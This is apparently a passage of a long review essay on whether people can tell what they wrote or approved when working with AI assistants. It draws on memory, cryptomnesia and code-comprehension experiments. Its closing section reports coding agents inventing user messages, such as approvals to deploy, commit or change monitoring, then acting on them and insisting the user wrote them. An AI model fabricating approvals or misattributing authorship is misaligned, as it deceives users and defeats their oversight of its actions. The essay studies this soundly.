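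An assistant would do both in one sentence if it wrote, "You may not remember, but you approved this on 4 March." The programmer knows that she forgets most small approvals, so the first half is true and makes the second half easier to accept. Her trust may also grow for good reason, because each time the assistant correctly reminds her of something she had forgotten, she learns that its records are better than her memory. Deferring to it will usually be right, but she may also defer when it is wrong, particularly if she asks it to check its own claim.

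### What applies to "you approved this"

Clicking "approve" is much more like pressing a key than like committing a crime or riding in a balloon, so the false-accusation experiments, which used trivial acts, apply better here than to police interrogations. Their high rates would be a poor guide to decisions the programmer would expect to remember, such as approving a product launch after weeks of argument.

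These experiments put much more pressure on people than an assistant does. An experimenter accused the Warwick students face to face, and refusing to sign meant a meeting with the professor in charge. The implanted-memory studies used repeated interviews and claims supposedly from a close relative. A programmer can ignore an assistant, so she should be less likely to give in to a claim she doesn't believe. But the students lost £6 by confessing, while a programmer usually loses nothing at the time by agreeing with an assistant, and arguing with it delays her work.

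The chatbot experiments tested memory for a video and an article, not for anything the participants had done. If the programmer did the work herself and her memory is equally fresh, the generation effect should help her remember it better than the witnesses remembered the robbery. But the witnesses took their first test within the hour, and she may hear the claim months after doing the work. Unlike the participants, she can also often look up what happened.

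Kassin and Kiechel, like Nash and Wade, accused only innocent people. Their experiments give a false-alarm rate but no hit rate, so we can't tell from them whether people who really had pressed the key or taken the money would have confessed any more readily.

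## Experiments on remembering who wrote what after working with AI

The programmer's memory may be unreliable even before anyone makes a false claim to her, especially for work she did with an AI assistant. A few recent experiments have measured this by having people write with a chatbot, or read statements from AI websites, and later asking them what they remember about the text or where it came from.

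### Taking a partner's ideas for one's own

Psychologists studied a similar problem between people long before chatbots. In unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, a person presents someone else's idea as her own because she has forgotten where she got it. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on it in 1989, in which groups of people named members of a category. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3 to 9% of cases.

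*Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm* (Landau and Marsh, 1997) describes the three tasks that became standard. Participants solve a puzzle with a partner, recall their own contributions, and then try to think of new solutions. Recalling one's own contributions is close to what the programmer does when a colleague asks what she changed in March. People can mistake a partner's answers for their own, and when they try to recall the partner's answers, they often include some of their own.

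In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a computer finding words in puzzles. They later plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, and the amount depended on how much time had passed and how thoroughly they had processed the words. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of such work, describes the source monitoring framework as the most plausible explanation.

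Working on another person's idea makes people more likely to remember it as their own. *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* reports two experiments in which people produced ideas and then either imagined or improved ideas they had been given. A week later, improving an idea had doubled the rate at which people recalled somebody else's idea as their own. It made no difference whether they had improved it for their own use or for an older adult's, so personal relevance doesn't seem to be the cause. A programmer who works out the details of an assistant's suggestion is improving someone else's idea in much the same way.

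### Ideas and sentences, with and without a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues extended this research to work with AI. Their 184 participants lived in the United States or Britain, and 139 used AI tools at least several times a week. Participants entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For half of the problems, they had a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and could only paste text from the chatbot and delete parts of it. For the other half, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting.

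Participants then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, using the chatbot for every second one. Each person ended up with about ten items in each of four combinations: their own idea and sentence, an AI idea with their own sentence, their own idea with an AI sentence, and AI help with both. The whole session took about 75 minutes.

About six days later, participants took a test that showed each of their 40 sentences and the 20 foils below the problem it addressed, but did not show the ideas. If they remembered working on an item, they judged the source of the idea and of the sentence, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the test would be about remembering their earlier work.

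Participants recognised 87% of their own items. For a typical participant, the study's statistical model estimates a rate of about 98% for items made without AI, 97% when only the idea came from AI, 95% when only the sentence did, and 88% when both did. This order fits the generation effect. The next table gives the results for the items they recognised.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence, idea | Confidence, sentence |
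| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 | 86 |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 | 83 |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 | 83 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 | 83 |

When people had written their own sentence about an AI idea, they said the idea was their own 62% of the time. This error rate isn't comparable to Brown and Murphy's 3 to 9%, because Brown and Murphy's participants mostly had to recall or invent items. Here, people saw the sentence and chose between two answers, so guessing would have produced 50% errors.

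When the chatbot had helped with the sentence, people also credited it with 36% of the ideas they had thought of alone. If an assistant wrote up the programmer's plan to speed up the build, she might later agree that the plan was the assistant's.

Some of the 62% may reflect a disagreement about credit. A participant might have described her own idea to the chatbot, pasted its wording into the form, and still felt a week later that she had thought of the idea alone, which counts as an error under the study's rules. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the errors, because the software made participants use the chatbot's words and they probably had few settled ideas about the problems.

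Zindulka and colleagues also report that the odds of correctly remembering who came up with an idea were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence than when the participant did both alone. Accuracy differed by less, at 37.7% compared with 92.4%. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they were about 0.6 to 1 with the AI's idea and 12 to 1 for work done alone.

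### Sentences they had never seen

The foils are the closest thing in the experiment to a claim about work a person never did. Participants said they remembered working on 39.2% of the foils about problems they had worked on, and 18.2% of the foils about problems they had never seen.

The 39.2% is surprisingly high, because Zindulka and colleagues had tried to make those foils easy to reject. Each contained an invented proper name, and one proposed to "Deploy AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" to collect microplastics. They avoided ordinary solutions in case a participant had written something similar. But the invented names may have made the foils look AI-generated, since a few participants said they took brand names as a sign of AI help. Someone who didn't recognise the kelp could have assumed that the chatbot suggested it and she pasted it in. A programmer who accepts much of an agent's work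 unread could explain almost any unfamiliar change the same way.

The 18.2% is harder to explain by memory, because those participants had never seen the problem or the solution. Some were probably careless or quick to say yes, and some of the 39.2% must have the same cause. The additional 21 points may come from knowing the topic, but the two sets of foils also differed in style, since those on unseen problems were mostly obvious solutions.

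With a hit rate of 87%, these false-alarm rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 for foils on familiar problems and 2.0 for the other foils. The 1.4 is close to the 1.35 for altered political opinions in Argentina, even though the delay before testing was a week here and only minutes there.

### Sure, and wrong

Participants' confidence varied much less than their accuracy. When the AI supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence, they correctly remembered whose idea it was 37.7% of the time and rated their confidence at 80 out of 100. When they had worked entirely alone, they were right 92.4% of the time and rated their confidence at 85.

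Asking a programmer whether she is sure helps a colleague only if she is more confident when she is right. For ideas, that depended on how people had worked. Participants who had done everything alone were 10.6 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, compared with 5.0 points for those who had used AI for both steps. When participants had used AI for only one step, the difference was under two points and could be due to chance. Confidence was somewhat more useful for sentences, with differences of between 5.5 and 11 points in all four combinations.

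At the end, participants estimated how many ideas and sentences they had assigned correctly. Their estimates were 12% too high for ideas and 6% too high for sentences. This comparison is rough, because their scores also included a point for every foil they rejected, which the question didn't cover. It is more telling that participants who thought they had done well on ideas had not reliably done better than the others (the correlation was .13).

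### Separating memory from guessing

A right answer may come from memory or from a lucky guess. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, which models the hidden steps behind an answer as branches, each with its own probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the expected share of answers produced that way, and a computer searches for the probabilities that best match the answers people gave.

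For ideas, the model estimated that participants recognised an item with probability 0.86. If they recognised it, they remembered the source of the idea with probability 0.39. If they didn't remember the source, they guessed "AI" with probability 0.43 and "own" with probability 0.57. A recognised AI idea can therefore go three ways:

- The person remembers that it came from AI (0.39) and answers correctly.
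- She doesn't remember (0.61) but guesses "AI" (0.43), and is right by luck. The probability of this is 0.61 × 0.43, or about 0.26.
- She doesn't remember (0.61) and guesses "own" (0.57). The probability is 0.61 × 0.57, or about 0.35, and she has claimed an AI idea as hers.

So by this estimate, people were right about 65% of the AI ideas they recognised, but remembered the source of only 39%.

People were more likely to remember the source of a sentence, with probability 0.62, and when they didn't remember, they tended to guess "AI" instead, with probability 0.60. At these rates, they would call about 15% of AI sentences their own and 23% of their own sentences AI-assisted. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a half-remembered idea resembles one's own thoughts, while a smooth sentence seems like a chatbot's. Participants could also see the sentence but not the idea, which probably explains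 much of the difference in memory.

The paper reports that the model reproduces the average rates well but not the way answers vary together. A single tree for both questions failed because people's answers about an idea and its sentence were too closely linked. The researchers then fitted two separate trees, but these still missed part of the pattern. They advise reading the probabilities as averages over all items.

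The averages combine two very different rates in the table, 62% for AI ideas with a sentence the participant wrote and 21% for AI ideas with a sentence the AI wrote. The model's 35% lies between them. The model can't produce the 62%, because even people who remembered nothing would call only 57% of AI ideas their own if they guessed as it assumes.

Applying the same equations separately to each kind of sentence gives a clearer picture. Let s be the probability of remembering the source and g the probability of guessing "AI", and assume that people remember the source of their own ideas and of AI ideas equally well. Then

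- they are right about an AI idea with probability s + (1 − s)g;
- they are right about their own idea with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − g).

The two add up to 1 + s. For sentences that participants wrote themselves, the table gives 0.377 + 0.924 = 1.301, so s is about 0.30 and g about 0.11. For AI sentences, the sum is 0.793 + 0.640 = 1.433, so s is about 0.43 and g about 0.63. People who had forgotten where an idea came from therefore guessed "own" 89% of the time if they had written the sentence, and "AI" 63% of the time if the chatbot had helped with it. This rough arithmetic on the published rates suggests that people inferred who had the idea from who wrote the sentence.

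Zindulka and colleagues conclude that using AI for both steps or neither helps people remember. But people could also get these cases right by assuming that the idea and the sentence have the same source, even if they remember nothing. That assumption would mislead the programmer when the sources differ. If an agent suggested turning off the check and she typed the edit and its description herself, she will probably conclude later that the suggestion was hers too.

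### Remembering the source or recognising the style

Participants might also have identified AI sentences by their style. When asked about their strategies, 58% mentioned cues such as tone, grammar, length or British versus American spelling. Zindulka and colleagues reply that participants attributed 79 to 92% of the sentences correctly, whereas studies of people's ability to spot AI text usually find an accuracy of 50 to 55%.

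This reply has two weaknesses. In studies of spotting AI text, people usually judge strangers' writing, but these participants could compare each sentence with their own style. Zindulka and colleagues also note elsewhere in the paper that near-chance results are found particularly among people who don't use AI regularly, and most of their participants use it regularly. They point out that AI help made people less likely to recognise an item, which being able to spot AI style wouldn't explain. That is a better argument that memory suffered, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy on sentences came from memory.

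If style helped participants remember who wrote each sentence, people may be less accurate with code or with text that an assistant has adapted to its user. A programmer can't recognize an agent's line by its spelling if the agent follows her project's conventions.

### Statements from AI and human websites

People also learn about their own projects by reading, and may later need to know whether something came from a colleague's message or an assistant's summary. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people keep track of this distinction without being asked to. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz, described six websites to them, and showed them 84 trivia statements in simplified screenshots of those sites. AI wrote the content on three of the sites, such as ChatGPT's, and people wrote the content on the other three,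 such as Wikipedia.

After a short unrelated task, participants took a surprise test on the 84 statements and 42 new ones. They marked each statement as new or chose the website they thought it had come from. The method relies on the pattern of mistakes, because someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT but remembers that an AI wrote it should choose another AI site, such as Gemini, more often than Wikipedia.

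Metzger and colleagues also used a multinomial processing tree to estimate what participants remembered. Participants could tell old statements from new ones well, with an estimated probability of 0.79. They remembered the exact website with a probability of 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human sites. When they didn't remember the exact site, they remembered what kind of site it was with a probability of 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human sites. These estimates imply that people would choose the right kind of site for about 51% of the AI statements they recognised and 57% of the human ones, compared with 50% by guessing.

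Metzger and colleagues note that participants may not have looked at the sources, since they barely remembered the websites either. People have little reason to care who wrote a piece of trivia, and a programmer would probably pay more attention to who told her that she had turned off a check. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on people to notice the source of what they read when nobody has asked them to.

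### Quoting one's own essay

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed study of memory for AI-assisted writing, tested whether people could quote their essays, not whether they knew who had written them. The 54 participants came from five universities around Boston. One group of 18 wrote with ChatGPT, another could use a search engine but no AI, and a third used no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay, and in an interview right afterwards the researchers asked them to quote any sentence from it without looking. The full paper reports how many people in each group quoted a sentence correctly.

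| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The question surprised people only in the first session. Once they expected it, most ChatGPT users could answer it, and the remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. Using ChatGPT therefore didn't prevent people from remembering their essays, but they apparently paid less attention to the wording when they had no reason to. Attribution claims usually come without warning, so the first session is more relevant to them.

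In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study would have needed about 159 participants. The small sample matters for the study's smaller effects and brain measurements, but a difference between 0 and 16 out of 18 is much too large to be due to chance. Their objections to the quotation measure are more serious here. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* doesn't explain how the researchers decided that a quotation was correct, and ChatGPT's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to memorise. The researchers also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test of whether they knew what their essay said, but didn't report the results. The study's project page calls the conclusions preliminary.

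Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and nine people who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper reports this session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places, which makes the results of little use. The researchers also showed each person the three essay topics they had chosen earlier. All nine who had worked without tools recognised all three, compared with three of the nine former ChatGPT users. This is the study's only evidence about memory over weeks or months, and it would be worrying if it held up, because forgetting that one wrote about a topic at all is worse than forgetting a sentence. But it comes from 18 volunteers, and the paper's summary of the session says the first group had eight people, not nine.

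Participants also said how much of each essay was theirs. After the first session, half of the ChatGPT users claimed full ownership and three claimed none, while 16 of the 18 people without tools claimed full ownership. Stanković and colleagues point out that these answers may reflect what each person contributed, since some used ChatGPT only for grammar. The researchers had saved the chat logs, but nobody compared the answers with them, so the study can't show how many people overstated their part.

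### When nobody suggests an answer

None of these researchers gave participants a false source. Zindulka and colleagues asked a neutral question and showed both possible answers on the screen, and Metzger and colleagues offered all six websites as choices.

In the experiments above, people said they remembered 39% of the solutions they had not seen, and they called 62% of the AI's ideas their own after writing the sentence themselves. People would probably accept an assistant's false claims about similar material more often than these rates imply. In the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, people accepted more false details after a chatbot had confirmed them than after a survey had only mentioned them.

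For true claims, the bias goes the other way. People credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence, but some would presumably have answered correctly if an assistant had told them the idea was theirs. A suggestion would thus raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and these experiments can't show which would rise more. If an assistant wrongly said "I suggested this", more people might credit it with their own ideas.

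People may also receive false information about the source of an idea much earlier, while they are still working. *Dead Cognitions* (2026) argues, without measurements, that chatbots routinely credit users with the chatbot's own ideas, for instance by turning a muddled request into a clear argument and presenting it as what the user meant. It also argues that training makes this worse, because the people who rate the answers are misled in the same way. If it is right, the participants in Zindulka's experiment may have met some of this flattery, since their chatbot's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Zindulka's paper doesn't report how often the chatbot told people that an idea was theirs.

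The participants also differed from the programmer in ways unrelated to suggestion. They had only a week to forget, but they knew far less about plastic in the oceans than she knows about her project, and six of them said the source was easier to judge for topics they already knew. They also worked without chat histories or earlier drafts, which is why Zindulka, in a statement from the University of Bayreuth, recommends documenting from the start how people create content. They had nothing to gain from a wrong answer either. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still didn't name the AI as its author, so outside the laboratory some people who claim to have written a text will remember that they didn't.

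## Studies of programmers' memory for their own code

People who write about ocean plastic for an experiment have little reason to remember what they wrote. A programmer may remember her project better, because she works on it for months and has to deal with the results. Several studies have asked programmers about their own code. None of the studies presented programmers with false claims about who had written the code, but they show what a programmer could use to judge such a claim from an assistant.

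She might recognise code as hers, explain what it does, or recall why she wrote it that way, and she can do any one of these without the others. She can read the settings file and explain what the disabled check used to catch, even if a colleague disabled it. To judge the claim about March, she has to recognise the edit and recall the reason for it.

### Code written by hand

In 2018, before AI assistants wrote much code, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, surveyed 60 developers from ten open-source projects. Each developer named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rated how well they knew it from 1 (barely its purpose) to 9 (its purpose, use and structure). The researchers then looked up when the developer had last changed the file and compared the ratings with a forgetting curve by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

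R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share of the memory that remains after t days, and s is the "memory strength", the number of days after which 37% remains. The researchers calculated s for each developer as −t / ln R. The median was 65 days among the 27 developers who had changed their file on only one day. With that median, a programmer who edited a file once would lose half of her familiarity with it in about 45 days and have about a quarter left after 90.

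The curve did not fit developers who had returned to a file repeatedly. One had worked on a file on 11 different days and still rated their familiarity with it 8 after 299 days, when the curve would put retention at about 1%. Across all 60 developers, familiarity correlated at .67 with the number of days on which they had changed the file and at .55 with the share of its lines they had written. Familiarity was unrelated to how closely they said they followed other people's changes. Programmers are therefore most likely to forget work such as a single edit to a settings file.

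The good fit for single edits is partly circular, because the researchers derived the 65-day figure from the same ratings. They also excluded 18 of the 78 people who responded, some for misjudging the file's length or the date of their last edit by more than 100%. Excluding people for such errors may have made forgetting look slower than it is.

The larger problem is that the survey shows only how much developers *think* they have forgotten, as Ünal, Tüzün and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development*. They planned an experiment to measure the effect of forgetting on developers' work. In a pilot with four people, two did extra tasks on a project during the week before a final task, which they finished in 73 and 99 minutes. The other two took 175 and 229 minutes. But the first pair had also been faster on the initial task. Relative to their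 own initial times, the first pair took about half as long on the final task and the second pair about three quarters as long, which is a much smaller difference.

### Checking what developers remember

In 2020, Krüger and Hebig, in *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, did test what developers knew. They questioned 17 developers about systems they had worked on, most of them small, and didn't let them look at the code. The interviewer chose which files and methods to ask about (a method is a named block of code that does one job). Afterwards, the interviewer and the developer went through the system together and marked the answers. On average, 80% were correct, but accuracy varied with the type of question:

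- On architecture, such as which file controls the system or what other parts a file relies on, developers got at least 79% right on every question.
- On history, they scored over 80% when naming a recently changed file or the owner of a file. Fewer than half could say how big a file was or when it had last changed.
- On code, they did well on what a file was for and what data it modified. On details of single methods, such as the inputs a method needs, they scored between 55% and 75%.

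The good score on ownership is weak evidence of accurate memory, since eight of the 17 systems had only one developer. The poor score on dates matters more for attribution claims. If an assistant dates a May edit to March, the programmer often won't be able to tell from memory that the date is wrong.

Developers were also more accurate on the kinds of question they considered important to remember. Most of them probably wouldn't consider one line in a settings file that important. Unlike the 2018 survey, Krüger and Hebig found no significant link between accuracy and the time since a developer's last edit, but they had only 46 data points and had not designed the study to look for one.

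The high score on what a file was for may be inflated. Often only the developer could tell whether her answer was right, so the researchers relied on her judgement after she had looked at the code again. A developer who had forgotten the original purpose could work one out from the code and then mark her earlier guess as correct.

The researchers asked the developers four times during the interview to rate how well they knew their system, from 0 to 100%. The average rating fell by 13.75 points from the first rating to the last, although eight people didn't change theirs and one raised theirs by five points. Some said the questions had shown them gaps in their knowledge. But the developers' first ratings were closer to their actual scores than their last ones were, and by the end most were rating themselves too low. Neither the first nor the last rating correlated significantly with accuracy,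 though with 17 people the study could have detected only a strong correlation.

A colleague would therefore learn little by asking the programmer how well she remembers the project. The timing of a false claim might also matter. If she has just struggled with several questions about her code, she may trust her memory less than it deserves and accept the assistant's version.

### Finding changes in code made with AI

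Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closest to testing whether people notice that someone has altered their code. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each of them wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The errors were small, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition. Participants didn't know about the test in advance, but once it began they knew there were errors to find.

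| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent | Finds that people put down to memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% |
| Made with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | not reported |

According to the abstract, people found 11% more errors in code they had written themselves. This is a relative increase. They found 124 of 140 errors (88.5%) in their own code and 112 of 140 (80%) in code they had not written, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The 20% saving in time is also relative.

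Oertel and colleagues ran their significance tests on the number of seconds a participant needed per error found. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, this was 32.5 seconds for handwritten code, 41.6 for generated code and 87.2 for unseen code. There is strong evidence that participants needed less time per error in generated code than in unseen code (p < .001). The advantage of handwritten over generated code is much less certain (p = .043), and the data are compatible with a time saving of anywhere from 1% to 38%. Participants had also spent about ten minutes longer on the code they wrote by hand, which may explain some of that advantage.

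The last column of the table is the most relevant to attribution claims. Participants said whether they had found each error because they remembered the original code or in some other way. Multiplying the figures suggests that they caught about 52% of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, but only about 27% of those in the generated code. They found other errors mostly by thinking about what the code should do, as they had to with code they had never seen.

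Reasoning of that kind won't help the programmer if the code works. A settings file with a disabled check doesn't look broken, so she can't tell from reading it that she didn't disable the check herself. The 52% and 27% are therefore a better guide to her chances than the 88.5% and 80%. They may be slightly too low, because someone who found an error by reasoning might have remembered the original a moment later. But they are probably too high for everyday work, since these participants were looking for changes and had last seen the code earlier in the same session.

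Participants were partly aware of the difference. Before the test, 12 of 33 rated their understanding of the handwritten code higher, three rated the generated code higher, and 18 gave both the same rating. Those who gave higher ratings found errors faster. In interviews, ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the method as "tests pass, zap, done".

The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its reasoning mode turned off. In the researchers' trials, its first attempt at one of the three tasks failed all ten times, so some participants must have had to fix its code. A current coding agent would seldom need help with a method that short, and its users might remember even less.

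### Recognising and explaining code from an agent

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested recognition more directly. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half the students used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

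| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these two snippets is in your code? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

The two snippets in the first question did the same thing, so students had to recognise the code or guess, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If they guessed only when they didn't recognise the code, agent users recognised about 19% of their snippets and chatbot users about 92%, minutes after submitting the code as their own work.

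The comparison isn't entirely fair. An AI model wrote the false snippets, so chatbot users were often choosing between their own code and a machine's, while agent users were choosing between two machine-written snippets. Balepur and colleagues checked that outsiders couldn't pick out the real snippets, but outsiders don't know how a particular student writes. Agent users also had about 50% more JavaScript to remember. Still, a programmer has the same difficulty telling machine-written code apart at work if everyone on her team uses the same agent.

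Agent users were also worse at explaining what their code was for. The two groups predicted the effect of a change equally well, perhaps because students could work this out from the snippet in front of them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully also tended to understand more. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through by typing their next request averaged 62%. The first group had also scored higher on an earlier web programming test, so their reviewing may not explain the difference.

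Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a more general kind of understanding. They had 52 developers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and let half use a GPT-4o assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to the summary on Anthropic's website, those who had used AI averaged 50% and those who hadn't averaged 67% (p = .01), with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The developers with AI weren't significantly faster.

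Scores varied widely among those who used AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people into six patterns of use. In three patterns, people relied on the assistant to write or debug the code, and average scores were between 24% and 39%. In the other three, people asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and average scores were between 65% and 86%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger ones may have asked better questions.

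The quiz tested knowledge of the library, not of the programs people had just written. It therefore suggests that a programmer who relies on AI will be less able to explain her code, but it can't show whether she would recognise it. The effect on understanding may not be universal. Oertel and colleagues cite two smaller experiments, with 15 and 21 participants, in which AI help made little difference to comprehension.

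### Recalling the reason

Most of these studies didn't test whether programmers remember why they chose one solution over another. Balepur and colleagues asked what a snippet was for, which any competent reader could work out from the code, and Krüger and Hebig asked the same about whole files.

Krüger and Hebig asked developers to name a recently changed file and give the reason for the change, and they scored over 80% on average. But this was an easy case, because the changes were recent and the developers picked the file themselves. The paper also gives only one combined score for the file and the reason.

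A proper test would need a record of the programmer's reason made at the time of the change. Researchers could ask programmers to explain some of their edits on the day they made them, then ask again months later and compare the answers. Until someone does this, there is no good estimate of how often a programmer would notice that an assistant had given the wrong reason for her edit. As in the choice blindness experiments, a fluent answer from her wouldn't prove that she remembered the real reason.

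If an AI agent proposed the edit, the programmer may have no reasoning of her own to remember, but she can still explain the code, and her explanation may sound like a memory.

### Does authorship still show understanding?

Software teams often use version histories to estimate who understands which part of a system. One common measure is the truck factor, the number of developers who would have to leave before a project was in serious trouble. A widely used algorithm identifies the experts on each file. It then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, and repeats until more than half of the files have no expert left.

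Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that AI has made all such measures invalid, because they assume that a person who wrote some code understands it. This assumption used to be reasonable, since a person generally had to write the code, and writing it usually forced them to think about how it worked. Now an AI agent can write a module, and a person can merge it into the project after studying every line, skimming it or reading none of it. The version history may look the same in all three cases. Wheeler concludes that one can now infer "nothing" about understanding from authorship, and that no reweighting of the data can fix this.

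Wheeler admits that the assumption was never perfect, since people have always forgotten code or pasted in things they didn't understand. The paper contains no new data, but Wheeler makes a falsifiable prediction that in projects where AI writes much of the code, a direct measure of understanding will predict how well teams handle unexpected faults better than the truck factor, which will fail to predict it. Nobody can test this yet, because no such measure exists for whole teams and systems.

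The experiments above partly test Wheeler's conclusion, and they support a weaker one. People who had made code with a chatbot found errors in it about twice as fast as in code they had never seen. Knowing that someone produced code with AI therefore still tells us something about how well they understand it, though less than if they had written it by hand. The same entry in a version history can come from someone who fully understands the code or someone who doesn't understand it at all, but this was also true when people pasted code from websites. Wheeler doesn't measure how often people understand the code they produce, which is the important question here.

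Wheeler may be closer to the truth about agents. Oertel and colleagues' participants had to write prompts, copy code across and get it to pass the tests, which takes more involvement than approving an agent's finished work. Balepur and colleagues' agent users could barely recognise their own snippets, but the experiment had no comparison group of people who had never seen the code, so we can't tell how much directing the agent had helped them.

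Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, tried the kind of correction that Wheeler rejects. Their measure of a developer's expertise in a file is

A programmer's score for a file is 5.28 + 0.23 ln(1 + lines added) + 0.36 (if she created the file) − 0.29 ln(lines in the file) − 0.19 ln(1 + days since her last change). The score rises with the number of lines she added and is higher if she created the file. It falls with the file's length and the time since her last change.

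Researchers compared code on GitHub with the ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked to in the same files, and estimated that developers had copied 39% of the code on average. In 24 popular projects, they then subtracted 39% of the lines that each developer had added to some of the files, as if ChatGPT had written those lines.

The average expertise score in the affected files fell only slightly, from 2.84 to 2.72. The formula uses the logarithm of the lines added, so removing 39% of them lowers the score by about 0.23 × 0.49, or 0.11, however many lines a developer added. The truck factor was more sensitive and changed in 87 of 120 simulations, nearly always downwards, but the median drop was only two developers. The simulation can't show whether the corrected figures are more accurate, because Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less from copied code and didn't measure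 what the developers knew.

Other data might allow a better correction. In exploratory analyses, Oertel and colleagues found that participants were slower to find errors if more of their final code came from the chatbot, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Balepur and colleagues found the link with reviewing habits. These results come from small groups, but they suggest that a record of how someone produced code could help estimate how well she understands it. Wheeler's objection is stronger against ordinary version histories, which rarely contain such information.

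A commit under a programmer's name is good evidence that the change came from her account, weaker evidence that she would recognise it, and weaker still that she knows the reason for it. An assistant that reads the version history might say that she decided to turn off a check, and a colleague might then ask her to confirm the reason because the same history suggests that she would know.

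## Reports and surveys from outside the laboratory

Evidence from everyday use comes from complaints and surveys, not from experiments in which researchers plant false claims and count how many people accept them. Some users have complained that an AI system credited them with messages they never wrote, and some researchers have asked people or organisations to check what others published in their name.

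### Messages the user never wrote

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes two such cases. He had been running Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off. In January 2026 he asked it to show him a preview of an article and list the five worst typos or errors. It found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the article and published it again.

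Dwyer could easily reject the claim that he wrote this message. He would have had to type it moments earlier, and a person who has just asked for the worst typos is unlikely to call them all intentional. His other case would be harder to reject later. The agent had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered as Dwyer, saying "That's enough, thanks!" and promising to look up the missing routes by hand. That message would be in character for a busy person, so if an assistant told Dwyer six months later that he had called off the search, he might well agree.

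Dwyer's follow-up from April, *Claude mixes up who said what*, adds cases from other people. One user's assistant wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, and then claimed the user had given that instruction. Another asked "Shall I commit this progress?" (save the changes to the version history) and took its own question as the user's approval.

Users in a forum thread from the same month, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, describe similar behaviour. Two of them had left Claude Code to monitor AI model training unattended. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message labelled as a human's and changed its monitoring to comply. In another user's session, the assistant had offered to commit a change and update its standing instructions. After a notice that a background task had finished, it wrote "Yes, please commit", followed by a request for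 a new default setting in future work. The user interrupted before it had changed anything and said they hadn't typed that. This assistant conceded at once that the message "wasn't yours", though it had looked like the user's.

Both users were right, but Dwyer's assistant insisted and this one backed down. A colleague reading the two exchanges could not have told from the assistants' reactions whom to believe.

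In several of these cases, the invented message answered a question that the assistant had just asked. Such an answer is easy to mistake for a real one later because the user could easily have given it. Similarly, people in the word-list experiments accept the missing word because it fits the other words on the list.

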